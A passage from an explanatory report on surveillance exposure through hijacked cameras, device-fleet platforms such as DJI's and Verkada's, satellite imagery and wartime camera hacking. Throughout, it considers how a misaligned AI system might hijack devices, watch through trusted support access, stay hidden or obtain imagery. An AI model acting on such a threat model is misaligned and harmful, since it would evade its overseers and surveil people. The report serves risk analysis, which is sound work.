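| Kimwolf, January 2026 | More than 2 million | Infected devices tracked by Synthient | Krebs on Security |
| GreedyRat, 2026 | More than 100,000 | Conservative estimate of devices active each day | The Hacker News |

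### Operation CameraSwarm

Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, one operator targeted cameras. The security company Hunt.io discovered this because the operator had accidentally left a server's files open to the internet. Hunt.io copied 2,616 of the files. Its report, *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), counts more than 14,530 devices compromised in those 35 days, most of them cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua.

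The operator got into 12,324 of the cameras by guessing passwords, the same method Mirai had used ten years earlier. The operator got into another 1,923 through known flaws in outdated software and added a hidden account to each. These accounts survive a password change and usually a factory reset, so an owner could do what most guides recommend and still have an intruder. The operator could reach the remaining 283 through Dahua's relay service, which connects owners to cameras behind a home router.

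The operator didn't need to invent much. Hunt.io credits the components to at least six other developers, and some were freely available online. The results were erratic. Nine of the 24 password-guessing runs in the recovered logs found nothing. Three attempts in one evening against the same list of about 55,000 addresses succeeded with none of them, then 0.044%, then 0.38%. Because trying an address takes almost no effort, an operator can use a list long enough to yield thousands of cameras even at a success rate far below 1%.

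The largest batch came from Mexican and Vietnamese internet providers. The operator later concentrated on Russia and neighbouring countries, and Ukraine had the largest share of the compromised cameras that Hunt.io could locate. This operator could therefore target a region, at least roughly, which the people running Mirai mostly didn't try to do.

CameraSwarm also differs from the botnets in that someone seems to have cared what the cameras showed. The software saved a picture from each camera it could and discarded frames that were both dark and featureless. It saved the stolen logins in a format that Dahua's own management program could load. SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* reports that Hunt.io has "moderate confidence" that the operator meant to hand the access to someone else. Nobody has established who the recipient would have been or what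 they wanted to see.

### What carries over to an AI operator

People ran these botnets, so applying the lessons to a misaligned AI system requires some inference. That inference is strongest for speed and skill. Mirai, a simple program, spread without anyone choosing its victims, and in 20 hours it infected more devices than anyone could have by hand. An AI operator wouldn't need to be especially fast or clever to take over devices this way. It would need about as much programming ability as the people who reused Mirai's code or assembled CameraSwarm's tools, and the ages of Kimwolf's suspects suggest that this level of skill isn't hard to reach.

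A botnet can spread across the world within a day, and an AI system using the same methods could too, but either would get whichever devices happened to be poorly secured. A denial-of-service attack can use devices almost anywhere, whereas a system trying to watch a particular port or street needs a camera there. Turnover is a similar problem. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reports that 74% of the addresses attacking in an early sample were active for two days or less. Some of those devices had probably just changed address, but botnets do constantly lose devices and replace them with others elsewhere, which wouldn't help a system that had lost its only camera on a street.

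Researchers also know more about noisy intruders than quiet ones. They could follow Mirai because it sent billions of messages to random addresses. Kimwolf's devices looked up their control server so often that for several weeks its domain name was among the most requested on the internet, at times ahead of Google's. GreedyRat was less conspicuous and ran for years before XLab described it. An intruder that only watched might also go unnoticed for a long time, so the known botnets are probably a poor guide to how quickly anyone would discover such an intruder.

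Defenders could use some of the same remedies against an AI operator as against a human one. Internet providers can block traffic, manufacturers can fix flaws, and courts can seize control servers. Arrest has no obvious equivalent when no person is behind the botnet, but an AI system needs computers to run on, and people can find and disconnect those.

The weakest inference is that an operator who can capture cameras can also watch through them. Antonakakis and colleagues mention extortion as something future malware might do with captured cameras, but the Mirai they studied was for denial-of-service attacks. The Spanish recorder was connected to eight cameras, and the program that had taken it over was guessing passwords. Flooding a website is also much easier than watching through a camera, because the traffic goes straight to the victim and the operator never has to receive it. If 200,000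 cameras each sent video at a modest 1 megabit per second, the operator would have to receive 200 gigabits per second, or about 2 million gigabytes a day, and someone or something would still have to look at the footage. Occasional still pictures would require far less data, and CameraSwarm's operator settled for those.

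## What happens when one company's systems open a whole fleet of devices?

The people behind Mirai and CameraSwarm had to get into each device separately, and most of their attempts failed. An intruder who gets into a manufacturer's fleet platform can skip that work, because the company has already connected every device to it. Outsiders have reached about 7,000 robot vacuums and 150,000 security cameras this way. In another case, Google concluded that a manufacturer had sold criminals access to more than a million of its TV boxes.

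### Why makers use central servers

Owners expect to check a camera or start a vacuum when they are away from home. Home routers usually block connections from outside, so the device contacts the manufacturer's server and keeps the connection open. The owner's phone connects to the same server, which passes commands to the device and sends video or maps back to the phone.

Companies also use these servers to send out updates, store recordings and help customers. Verkada, an American company, sells cameras to schools, hospitals and other organisations. Its customers use a web platform called Command to watch live video, change settings and look through old footage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), Verkada's staff could also view customers' cameras through Command when providing technical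 support.

### Identity and permission

Before a server sends anyone a picture, it should check who is asking and what that person may see. The first check, *authentication*, can use a password or a token, which is a string of characters that an app sends to prove whose account it is using. The second check is called *authorisation*. A hotel that checks all its guests' passports and then gives each one a key that opens every room has good authentication but no working authorisation.

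Owners can do almost nothing about a failure of authorisation. A strong password doesn't help, because the intruder logs in as another customer or as a member of staff. A router that blocks incoming connections doesn't help either, because the intruder doesn't have to contact the device from outside.

### The DJI Romo

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to use a PlayStation controller to steer his new robot vacuum, a Romo made by the Chinese drone company DJI. To do this, he needed an app that could communicate with DJI's servers and the token that proved he owned the vacuum. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* explains that the servers accepted his token but also treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 other vacuums.

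Azdoufal demonstrated this to a reporter from The Verge on 10 February 2026. According to the reporter's article, reproduced in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, in nine minutes Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. The messages gave each vacuum's serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, brought the total to over 10,000 devices. A colleague of the reporter was reviewing a Romo and supplied its serial number. From another country, Azdoufal could see that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the home.

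The evidence for live video and sound is less direct. Azdoufal said he had tested both with a friend. A French technology executive said that a limited version of the app had shown him his own vacuum's camera feed before he had paired the device. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked access to strangers' cameras and microphones, so the reporter saw live video only from Azdoufal's own vacuum. DJI acknowledged that the flaw could in theory have let someone watch other owners' live video.

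Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with the servers. He chose the task, supplied the vacuum and its token, and decided to make the problem public. The Verge doesn't report that the assistant went looking for other people's vacuums, so it was doing what its user asked, not acting out of misalignment. The case is still relevant to what an AI system could do, because coding assistants do the kind of technical work that gave him access to vacuums in 7,000 homes every day. Azdoufal isn't a security professional, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, warns that such tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. But this flaw may have been easy to find anyway, since DJI says that its own staff found it and that two independent researchers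 then reported it.

### How DJI responded

DJI says it discovered the problem in late January and repaired it with two updates, on 8 and 10 February. The first update missed some of DJI's servers. On the morning of the demonstration, a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, the Verge reporter watched thousands of vacuums appear on Azdoufal's map. By the next morning, Azdoufal could no longer reach any of them, including his own.

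DJI also stressed that it had always encrypted the vacuums' traffic. DroneXL (2026) called this true but "beside the point", because encryption protects data on its way to and from the server, and the server was giving readable data to the wrong customer. Azdoufal had found other flaws, and at least one was still unfixed on 17 February.

In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Its earlier statement to The Verge was a little more cautious, attributing nearly all the activity to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". Outsiders can't check either statement without DJI's records. Azdoufal later shared an email in which DJI offered him $30,000 for one of his discoveries, and DroneDJ (2026) reports that the company confirmed paying an unnamed researcher.

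The Romo had passed several independent security assessments in 2025, before the flaw became public. According to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, one confirmed that the vacuum had no default password and could install updates securely, and another included attempts to break into the product. Those protections are useful against something like Mirai, but they didn't prevent a failure on DJI's servers, so a buyer who chose the Romo for its certificates would have been no safer from this flaw. TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum* reports that the next model, announced in September 2026, has a mode that cuts its internet connection.

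Other manufacturers have had similar trouble. In 2024, hackers took over vacuums made by Ecovacs and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse. The next year, South Korean government agencies found flaws in vacuums from three companies that could let intruders see video or photos, while Samsung's and LG's models did well.

### One supplier behind 300 brands

In May 2026, Azdoufal reported a much larger problem at Meari Technology, a Chinese company that makes baby monitors and security cameras for other firms to sell under their own names. According to PetaPixel's *Anyone Could Have Been Watching Your Kids on Certain Baby Monitors* (2026), a single key he extracted from Meari's Android app gave him access to 1.1 million cameras in 118 countries. The reports don't establish that criminals had used the same key.

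More than 300 camera brands rely on Meari's hardware, apps and servers, according to *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws* (Underhill, 2026). Two neighbours could therefore buy different brands and still depend on the same servers. Surveys that group devices by the name on the login page can easily miss this kind of concentration.

### Verkada's support account

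While the Romo's servers gave an ordinary customer too much access, the intruder at Verkada took over a support account that was meant to have access to everything. In March 2021, Verkada failed to take proper precautions during a server update, and the intruder used the resulting weakness to get into the account. Verkada (2021) said that the stolen credentials let the intruder bypass its authorisation system, including two-factor authentication, which asks for something besides a password.

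The account gave access to more than 150,000 live cameras. The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint says the intruder saw patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, children playing, and prisoners in their cells. It also says the intruder ran commands on customers' cameras and took several gigabytes of data, including floor plans and Wi-Fi credentials. These are allegations from a case that Verkada settled, but they draw on the company's own investigation.

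The intruder watched only a small part of what was available. The complaint puts the number of cameras accessed in the thousands, some of them for 90 minutes or more. Bloomberg Law's *Verkada Says Hackers Accessed Cameras of 95 Customers* (2021) gives Verkada's first count of the customers affected, less than 2% of about 6,000, and Verkada's *Summary* later raised it to 97. One person could hardly have done much more in the time. Looking at each of 150,000 cameras for ten seconds would take

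150,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 417 hours,

or more than 17 days without a break. Command offered a shortcut, because its "People Analytics" feature let customers search for people by face or by the colour of their clothes. The intruder used it. Someone who breaks into a fleet platform may therefore get tools for interpreting the video along with the video itself.

One of the customers was Cloudflare, the company whose botnet figures appear above. Its expertise in internet security didn't protect its office cameras from a failure at their supplier. Cloudflare's *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* dates the first unauthorised access to its cameras to 14:51 UTC on 8 March. The intruder later ran a command on a camera in San Francisco and downloaded recordings from the front door and a lift. Cloudflare learned of the breach from a reporter 27 hours after the first access. Verkada also learned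 of it from the media, after the intruder had contacted journalists.

Verkada had warnings before the larger breach. Three months earlier, another intruder had installed Mirai on one of its servers and used it for denial-of-service attacks. Verkada didn't notice for more than two weeks, until Amazon's security staff flagged the activity. Two outside firms then told Verkada about gaps in its security. In July 2021, after the larger breach, an assessor found a flaw, much like DJI's, that let people retrieve other organisations' video.

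The settlement required Verkada to run a security programme with outside audits. The company also paid a $2.95 million penalty, but this was for unwanted marketing emails, according to the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency that referred the case.

### Backdoors installed before sale

DJI and Verkada failed to keep outsiders off their platforms. In the x.cpe case, the manufacturer let them in on purpose, according to *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). Google has "high confidence" that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of Android TV boxes, built a backdoor into its devices and sold access to criminals. The backdoor, a hidden way to control a device without the owner's permission, was in the firmware, the software installed at the factory. It enrolled more than 1.3 million boxes in a botnet.

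Google and its partners took down the botnet's control servers in late October 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI separately counted 1,472,554 infected devices across 206 models between June and October. Malaysia, Brazil, Iraq, Mexico and Taiwan had the most. Most of the infected devices were TV boxes, but the backdoor also turned up in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices.

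The criminals mainly used the boxes as residential proxies and to fake views of online ads. The operators could also use the backdoor to install programs, capture the screen and map the home network. This access is less useful for surveillance than access to Verkada's cameras, because a screenshot from a TV box doesn't show who is in the room.

Buyers had little chance of avoiding the backdoor. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that Videostrong got it past Google's certification tests by loading the malicious code only after a box had first started up. If the owner removed the program, it reinstalled itself at the next restart. Google has since changed its tests and banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices. Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes a similar method in an earlier operation, BADBOX 2.0, in which some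 devices came with a backdoor and others downloaded one when they first started.

### One repair for everyone

Central control also has the large advantage that a company can protect every device at once. When DJI corrected its servers, it protected every Romo owner, including those who never heard about the problem. The two updates were only two days apart, although DJI had known about the flaw for a week or more before the first. Verkada shut the intruder out of all 150,000 cameras at about noon in California on 9 March, roughly two hours after the reporter contacted Cloudflare. Nobody could do that for the cameras in Operation CameraSwarm, where each owner would have to secure their own.

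This advantage depends on the company knowing about the problem and wanting to fix it. Verkada didn't know about its problem until the media told it. Videostrong, if Google is right, was itself responsible for the backdoor on its boxes. Google could only cut off the control servers, which stopped the operators from giving orders but left the backdoor in place. Google expects the takedown to cut criminals off from at least 10 million more devices, which were infected in other ways with the same add-on programs, but warns that the criminals tend to switch quickly to new tools. A company that can send a repair to every device can also send them all malicious software, and so can anyone who takes over its servers.

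A well-run platform is probably safer than a recorder whose owner never updates it. The published cases don't include how often platforms fail, so we can't tell from them which arrangement exposes more people to intruders over time. But the largest single failure matters more than the average one when the concern is a misaligned AI system, and platforms make much larger failures possible.

Picking a target is also easier with a platform than with a botnet. Verkada's platform held addresses, floor plans and maps of camera locations, so an intruder could look for a particular hospital or jail, as long as it was a Verkada customer. It is hard to say how long an AI system could keep such access. The intrusions at Verkada and DJI ended quickly, but in both cases the person responsible had gone public, which a system trying to stay hidden wouldn't do.

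A misaligned AI system might be able to watch through customers' cameras without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw. Verkada's support staff could view customers' cameras as part of their work, and a company that gave an AI agent the same job might give it the same access. Lichtenberg's article quotes Sébastien Cano of Thales, which sells security products, as warning about "automated systems that have been trusted too quickly". None of the companies in these cases is known to have given an AI agent this kind of access.

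## How exposed is satellite imagery?

Anyone can lawfully get satellite images of most of the Earth's surface, whereas an outsider had to break into Verkada to see through its cameras. The European Union and the United States give away images from their satellites, and companies sell sharper ones. Stealing imagery only makes sense for someone who wants more detail, faster delivery, secrecy, or pictures that the operators won't sell.

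### What the pictures show

A satellite image's resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 metres, a car is smaller than a pixel and blends into the road. At 30 centimetres, the same car is about 15 pixels long, but a person seen from above fills only a pixel or two. Even the sharpest commercial images are too coarse to identify anyone by their face.

How current a picture is depends on the revisit time (the time before a satellite or group of satellites images the same place again) and the delivery delay. Images from the Sentinel satellites of the EU's Copernicus programme normally become public within a few hours, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026). SpaceWar reports a similar delay for high-resolution images from the Californian company Planet Labs. The commercial figures below are roughly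 what the operators advertise, and customers often wait longer.

| Satellites | Resolution | Revisit time | Usual delay | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 (free, US) | 30 m | 8 days | A day or less | A cleared forest | A single house |
| Sentinel-2 (free, EU) | 10 m | 5 days | A few hours | A large ship | A car |
| Sentinel-1 (free, EU, radar) | About 5 × 20 m | About 6 days | A few hours | A ship at night | The ship's cargo |
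| Planet, daily survey | 3 to 4 m | About a day | Hours | A new building | The make of a vehicle |
| Planet, high resolution | About 50 cm | On order | A few hours | A damaged roof | A person's clothing |
| Airbus Pléiades Neo | 30 cm | Up to twice a day | Hours | The type of an aircraft | Its registration number |
| Vantor (formerly Maxar) | 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day in some places | Hours | Cars in a car park | A number plate |

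Free satellite images are good enough for a lot of serious work. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an article on imagery during that year's war with Iran, describes how reporters used Copernicus to find a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres and tankers that were probably loading at Iran's main oil terminal. But the *Washington Post* needed high-resolution images to identify individual damaged buildings on American bases.

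Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, and somewhat more than half of the land. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they send out radio pulses and record the echoes. The investigative group Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. But a radar image shows how strongly surfaces reflect the pulses, so it has no natural colour. Tall buildings also seem to lean over, and metal objects can appear as featureless bright spots. Companies such as Iceye and Capella Space sell much sharper radar images, but these are still harder to read than photographs.

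### How much of a week does a satellite see?

Planet has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day. No other commercial operator covers so much ground so often. Vantor can photograph some places more often, but it can't do that everywhere.

Suppose someone wants to follow events at a warehouse that Planet photographs daily. Each exposure lasts a fraction of a second, but let's generously count it as a full minute of observation. A week has 7 × 24 × 60 = 10,080 minutes, so the share of the week observed is

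7 ÷ 10,080 ≈ 0.07%.

If cloud hides the warehouse on half the days, this falls to about 0.035%. Sentinel-2 passes every five days, so it would take 1.4 pictures a week even under clear skies. Vantor advertises up to 15 passes a day, which would give 105 pictures a week and cover about 1% of that time on the same generous assumption. A working street camera opposite the warehouse would cover the whole week.

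The chance of catching an event depends mostly on how long it lasts. If a lorry arrives at a random time and unloads for two hours, a daily picture catches it with probability 2 ÷ 24, or about 8%, and cloud on half the days cuts that to 4%. A ship that stays in port for three days is in view for three pictures. If the weather each day is independent, the chance of at least one clear picture is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

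Planet's daily survey also passes at about the same time each morning, so even weeks of images could miss a delivery that always comes at night. An AI system that could interpret the images could use satellites to follow the construction of a power station or the build-up of an army, but it would learn very little about where a particular person goes.

### From the order to the customer

The imagery pipeline starts with tasking, when the operator tells a satellite what to photograph. Customers can lawfully request images by placing an order. An intruder in the ordering system could place orders in someone else's name, or read existing ones to learn what customers are watching. A buyer with enough money can also shut out other customers. In October 2001, as CJR recounts, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution.

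Software on the satellite controls image capture, and customers can't access it. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Willbold and colleagues, who examined the built-in software of three satellites. They found flaws that could let an outsider bypass login checks, run their own code, read data or change settings. All three were small research satellites, so the results are weak evidence about large commercial fleets.

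For *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems*, Idan, Cohen Galor and colleagues (2026) ran automated security checks on 126 public code repositories. Possible flaws were widespread but more concentrated in some projects. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that anyone could break into a particular mission, since an operator may not use the flawed code or may have protected it separately. Fixing flaws is much more expensive in orbit than on the ground.

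The satellite then sends its pictures down by radio. The signal covers a wide area, and anyone there with suitable equipment can receive it and, unless it is encrypted, read it. Some weather satellites broadcast unencrypted on purpose, but other satellite users seem to have left sensitive traffic unencrypted by mistake. In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied satellites that relay communications from fixed positions above the equator. Using an ordinary dish, they picked up text messages, phone calls, military information and internal bank traffic. UC San Diego's *The Sky Is Full of Secrets* puts the cost of the equipment at about $800.

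Zhang and colleagues only listened to satellite signals, and they intercepted communications rather than satellite photographs. Imaging satellites mostly fly far lower than the satellites in the study and cross the sky in minutes, so they are harder to follow with a fixed dish. We can't tell from the study how many imagery downlinks lack encryption, but it shows that large organisations can broadcast secrets for a long time without noticing.

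The best-known attack on a satellite service also targeted communications. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers got into the network that managed Viasat's internet service and sent damaging commands to tens of thousands of customers' modems. Customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connections, but the satellite kept working. The attack resembles the failures of DJI's and Verkada's fleet platforms more than the theft of imagery, because access to one management network gave the attackers control of many devices.

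Ground stations receive the pictures and also transmit commands, so an intruder there might be able to control a satellite as well as see its pictures. The main official account of such an attempt comes from the 2011 annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. It describes interference with two American imaging satellites, Landsat 7 and Terra, in 2007 and 2008. In the two most serious events, one lasting at least two minutes and the other at least nine, someone completed every step needed to command Terra but didn't send any commands. NASA confirmed two suspicious events and said that nobody had captured data. The commission noted that the methods were consistent with Chinese military writings but didn't establish who was responsible.

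The US government already published images from both satellites, so the danger was that someone might steer or damage a spacecraft. The incidents are old, and very few similar ones have been made public since. Operators may have improved their defences or kept later incidents secret.

After a ground station receives the images, they are stored as files on processing and archive servers. Customers can lawfully access them through an account, and a stolen password would give an intruder whatever that customer is allowed to see. A staff account could give access to far more, as Verkada's support account did.

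Space organisations suffer ordinary computer break-ins. In October 2024, an intruder got into a system containing employees' personal data at Maxar Space Systems, a satellite manufacturer and sister company of the imagery firm now called Vantor. At the end of December 2025, the European Space Agency confirmed a breach of a few servers outside its corporate network, which it said supported unclassified engineering work. Neither breach is known to have exposed unreleased satellite images. The two cases suggest that office computers and passwords are easier for an intruder to compromise than a spacecraft.

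### Who can cut off access?

Someone who relies on lawful access can lose it without warning. Companies choose their customers, and sanctions and export controls further limit whom they can sell to. Vantor can limit who orders new images or buys old ones of areas where American and allied forces are operating, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

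The US government can also order American operators to withhold images for national security. This power, called shutter control, comes from the licence that operators have needed since 1992. A 2020 update requires any limit to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". CJR reports that the government has never formally used this power; in 2026, it made requests instead.

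The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. On 6 March, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days. Less than a week later, it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet insisted then that the decision was its own. On 4 April, it stopped releasing images of the region indefinitely, except in selected cases, and told customers that the government had asked all imagery providers to do so. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Vantor denied receiving such a request but was already applying its own restrictions.

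Free imagery is subject to the same pressure. On 26 May, American officials asked the EU to delay some Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images by 24 hours, and the EU agreed on 13 July. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images' release* (2026) describes the area as the Gulf region, but the Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) covers only part of the Gulf of Oman. The EU may also limit public images elsewhere. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* describes apparent gaps in Sentinel-2 coverage there, and Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reports that an investigation found a 24-hour lag in images of Gaza and the West Bank.

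*250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reports that in early July Planet reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. Apollo Mapping, which resells imagery, says in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that by October the areas where it couldn't deliver high-resolution pictures had shrunk significantly. Those areas had included some places in Europe and North America.

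The restrictions were still in place at the end of November, when Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the images help people assess harm to civilians. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry.

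It isn't clear that withholding imagery kept useful pictures from Iran. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies, and Iran had other sources. It published its own satellite pictures of more than a hundred strikes on sites controlled by the US and its partners. In May, the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with imagery. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, told the *New York Times* that China could easily provide pictures of the areas for which American companies were withholding images.

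How much a delay helps depends on the target. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in the 24 hours before a delayed Sentinel image appears, so the image is nearly useless for attacking it. A fuel depot will still be in the same place after two weeks. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that he wasn't sure the indefinite hold did. He suspected that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment, since satellite images had shown strikes on civilians and more damage to American bases than officials had admitted. The government gave CJR no explanation.

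Journalists and researchers worked around the restrictions by buying from Airbus, for a few hundred dollars or less per picture, or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Others combined free images with videos from social media. They still missed stories they would have found in Planet's daily pictures. Even a government can lose access if it depends on one supplier. In 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to imagery that Washington had paid for. *Maxar відновила доступ до супутникових знімків для України* (Коваленко, 2025) reported its return on 12 March.

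A misaligned AI system could download free images as easily as anyone else. To buy sharper ones, it would need money and an identity the seller would accept, or a person willing to order for it. A wartime hold would affect it like any other customer, unless it had broken into the operator's systems. Withholding images also increases what an intruder could gain. Planet kept taking pictures during its blackout, so for almost three months its archive contained images of the war that few customers could buy.

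### False imagery and stolen imagery

People can falsify satellite images without access to a satellite. On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users generate artificial satellite images of real places. It withdrew the tool the next day because people were sharing screenshots that seemed to break its rules, according to Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Google said in its defence that the images carried an AI watermark and never appeared in Google Earth for other users, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). These safeguards offered little protection against screenshots on social media, where most viewers wouldn't check for a watermark.

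People were falsifying satellite evidence before AI made it easy. In July 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures to support its claim that Ukraine had shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Bellingcat compared them with commercial images of the same sites and concluded that the Russian pictures had been taken weeks before their stated dates, so the deception could have required only putting wrong dates on real photographs.

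The *Washington Post* used a similar comparison in 2026 to test Iran's pictures of damaged American bases. Reporters compared them with the latest available high-resolution images from Planet and less detailed ones from Copernicus to see what had changed after the strikes. The Iranian pictures appeared to be genuine. In older Planet images, the reporters also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's pictures didn't show. In total they identified 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

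This kind of check works because a forger would have to fool several independent operators at once. Someone who altered pictures inside one company's archive would have an advantage over someone posting fakes online, since customers would receive the false version from a supplier they trust. But another company's satellite might photograph the same site within a day or so and expose the change. No case of such tampering seems to be public.

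Comparison is much less reliable for small details and in the first hours after an event. Sentinel-2 images can show that a large building is gone, but not that there is a hole in its roof. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because people are still arguing about what happened. Planet's four-day hold already covered that whole period. Evan Hill, a *Post* reporter, could have been fully confident in the Iranian images if he'd had newer ones from Planet. Withholding real images from an enemy therefore also gives forgers more time before their fakes can be checked.

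False imagery is probably a greater danger than stolen imagery in most circumstances. Someone who steals an ordinary commercial picture gains little that a customer couldn't buy, whereas a convincing fake could lead a government to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Theft matters more during a blackout, when stolen pictures could reveal troops or ships that nobody else outside the operator can see. An AI system that depended on satellite images could be deceived by fakes too, and would need to draw on more than one company's archive to protect itself.

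## What have armies learned from hacked cameras?

A street camera can show where a particular car goes each day, which a satellite can't. Russia, Israel and Iran have all reportedly hacked cameras in wartime. Their campaigns are the best evidence of how much hacked cameras reveal, because these intruders wanted the pictures, while most botnet operators wanted only the internet connection. The accounts come mainly from intelligence services, unnamed officials and security companies, who rarely publish their evidence.

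### Russia and the supply routes to Ukraine

In May 2025, security agencies from 11 countries reported that unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had spent more than two years breaking into Western transport and technology organisations. The unit, often called Fancy Bear, also "likely used" private cameras near border crossings, military bases and railway stations to follow supplies into Ukraine, according to the agencies' report, *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (NSA, 2025). It used traffic cameras open to the public as well.

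In the agencies' sample of more than 10,000 cameras that the unit had targeted, Ukraine accounted for 81.0% of the attempts, Romania for 9.9%, Poland for 4.0%, Hungary for 2.8% and Slovakia for 1.7%. Ukraine and these four neighbors together accounted for 99.4%. The unit had chosen to target a particular region, as CameraSwarm's operator did later.

Some newspapers reported these attempts as successes. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia hacks thousands of cameras in Ukraine and EU* (2025), which cites The Guardian, reports that the GRU gained access to about 10,000 cameras. The agencies wrote only that the unit had targeted them, so the sample may include many cameras it failed to access. Some attempts did work. NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, which co-signed the advisory, lists still images and technical details among the data the unit collected. Nobody has published the number of cameras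 the unit accessed, which could be a few dozen or several thousand.

The unit could have learned little about a shipment from cameras alone. A picture from a border crossing might show a covered lorry, but not its cargo or destination. The unit also broke into accounts at transport companies and looked for shipping manifests and train schedules, which gave the sender, recipient, route, container numbers and contents of aid shipments. Someone with those details could use a camera to check that a shipment had passed, and when.

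SSU, Ukraine's security service, reported finding two hacked cameras in Kyiv after a Russian missile attack on 2 January 2024. One was on the balcony of a block of flats, where residents used it to monitor the area. The intruders changed its angle and streamed the picture to YouTube. The other overlooked a car park. According to SSU, the cameras showed air defences at work and the location of critical infrastructure, and Russia used them to prepare and adjust strikes. SSU doesn't identify a strike that changed because of the footage. It had also blocked about 10,000 cameras since the full-scale invasion began, but that figure covers cameras Russia could have used, not only those it had hacked.

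The strongest official statement came in July 2026 from the Dutch general and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD. They report in *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* (2026) that at least one Russian intelligence service is spying through cameras in Ukraine, the Netherlands and several other EU and NATO countries. The service uses image-recognition software to search the footage for military vehicles and their loads. In Ukraine, Russia has used the information in attempts to kill soldiers and destroy equipment. The Dutch services have not seen the information used to support attacks elsewhere.

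They state this as a finding, whereas the agencies a year earlier had written "likely". The advisory is good evidence that Russia uses hacked cameras to find targets, but it gives little evidence of how often this works, because it doesn't include any of the footage or estimate how many attacks the footage helped. Moscow has repeatedly denied hacking Western countries, according to The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks*.

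The Record also reports that the Dutch services found only a small number of compromised cameras along military routes in the Netherlands. Censys' *Inside Russia's Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign* counts more than 45,000 cameras in the country that can be reached from the internet. A few may be enough to watch for convoys, because a convoy has to use particular roads. Censys also notes that Dutch intelligence once hacked security cameras to watch a group of Russian hackers known as Cozy Bear.

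In October 2026, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that intruders were getting into Dahua cameras and recorders. They had watched video, changed settings and created accounts for themselves. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine* (2026), the team didn't disclose the victims, the dates, the number of devices or the culprit. The activity resembles Operation CameraSwarm and a smaller campaign in which a Russian-speaking operator compromised 58 devices, but none of this establishes that an army was involved.

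### Tehran's traffic cameras

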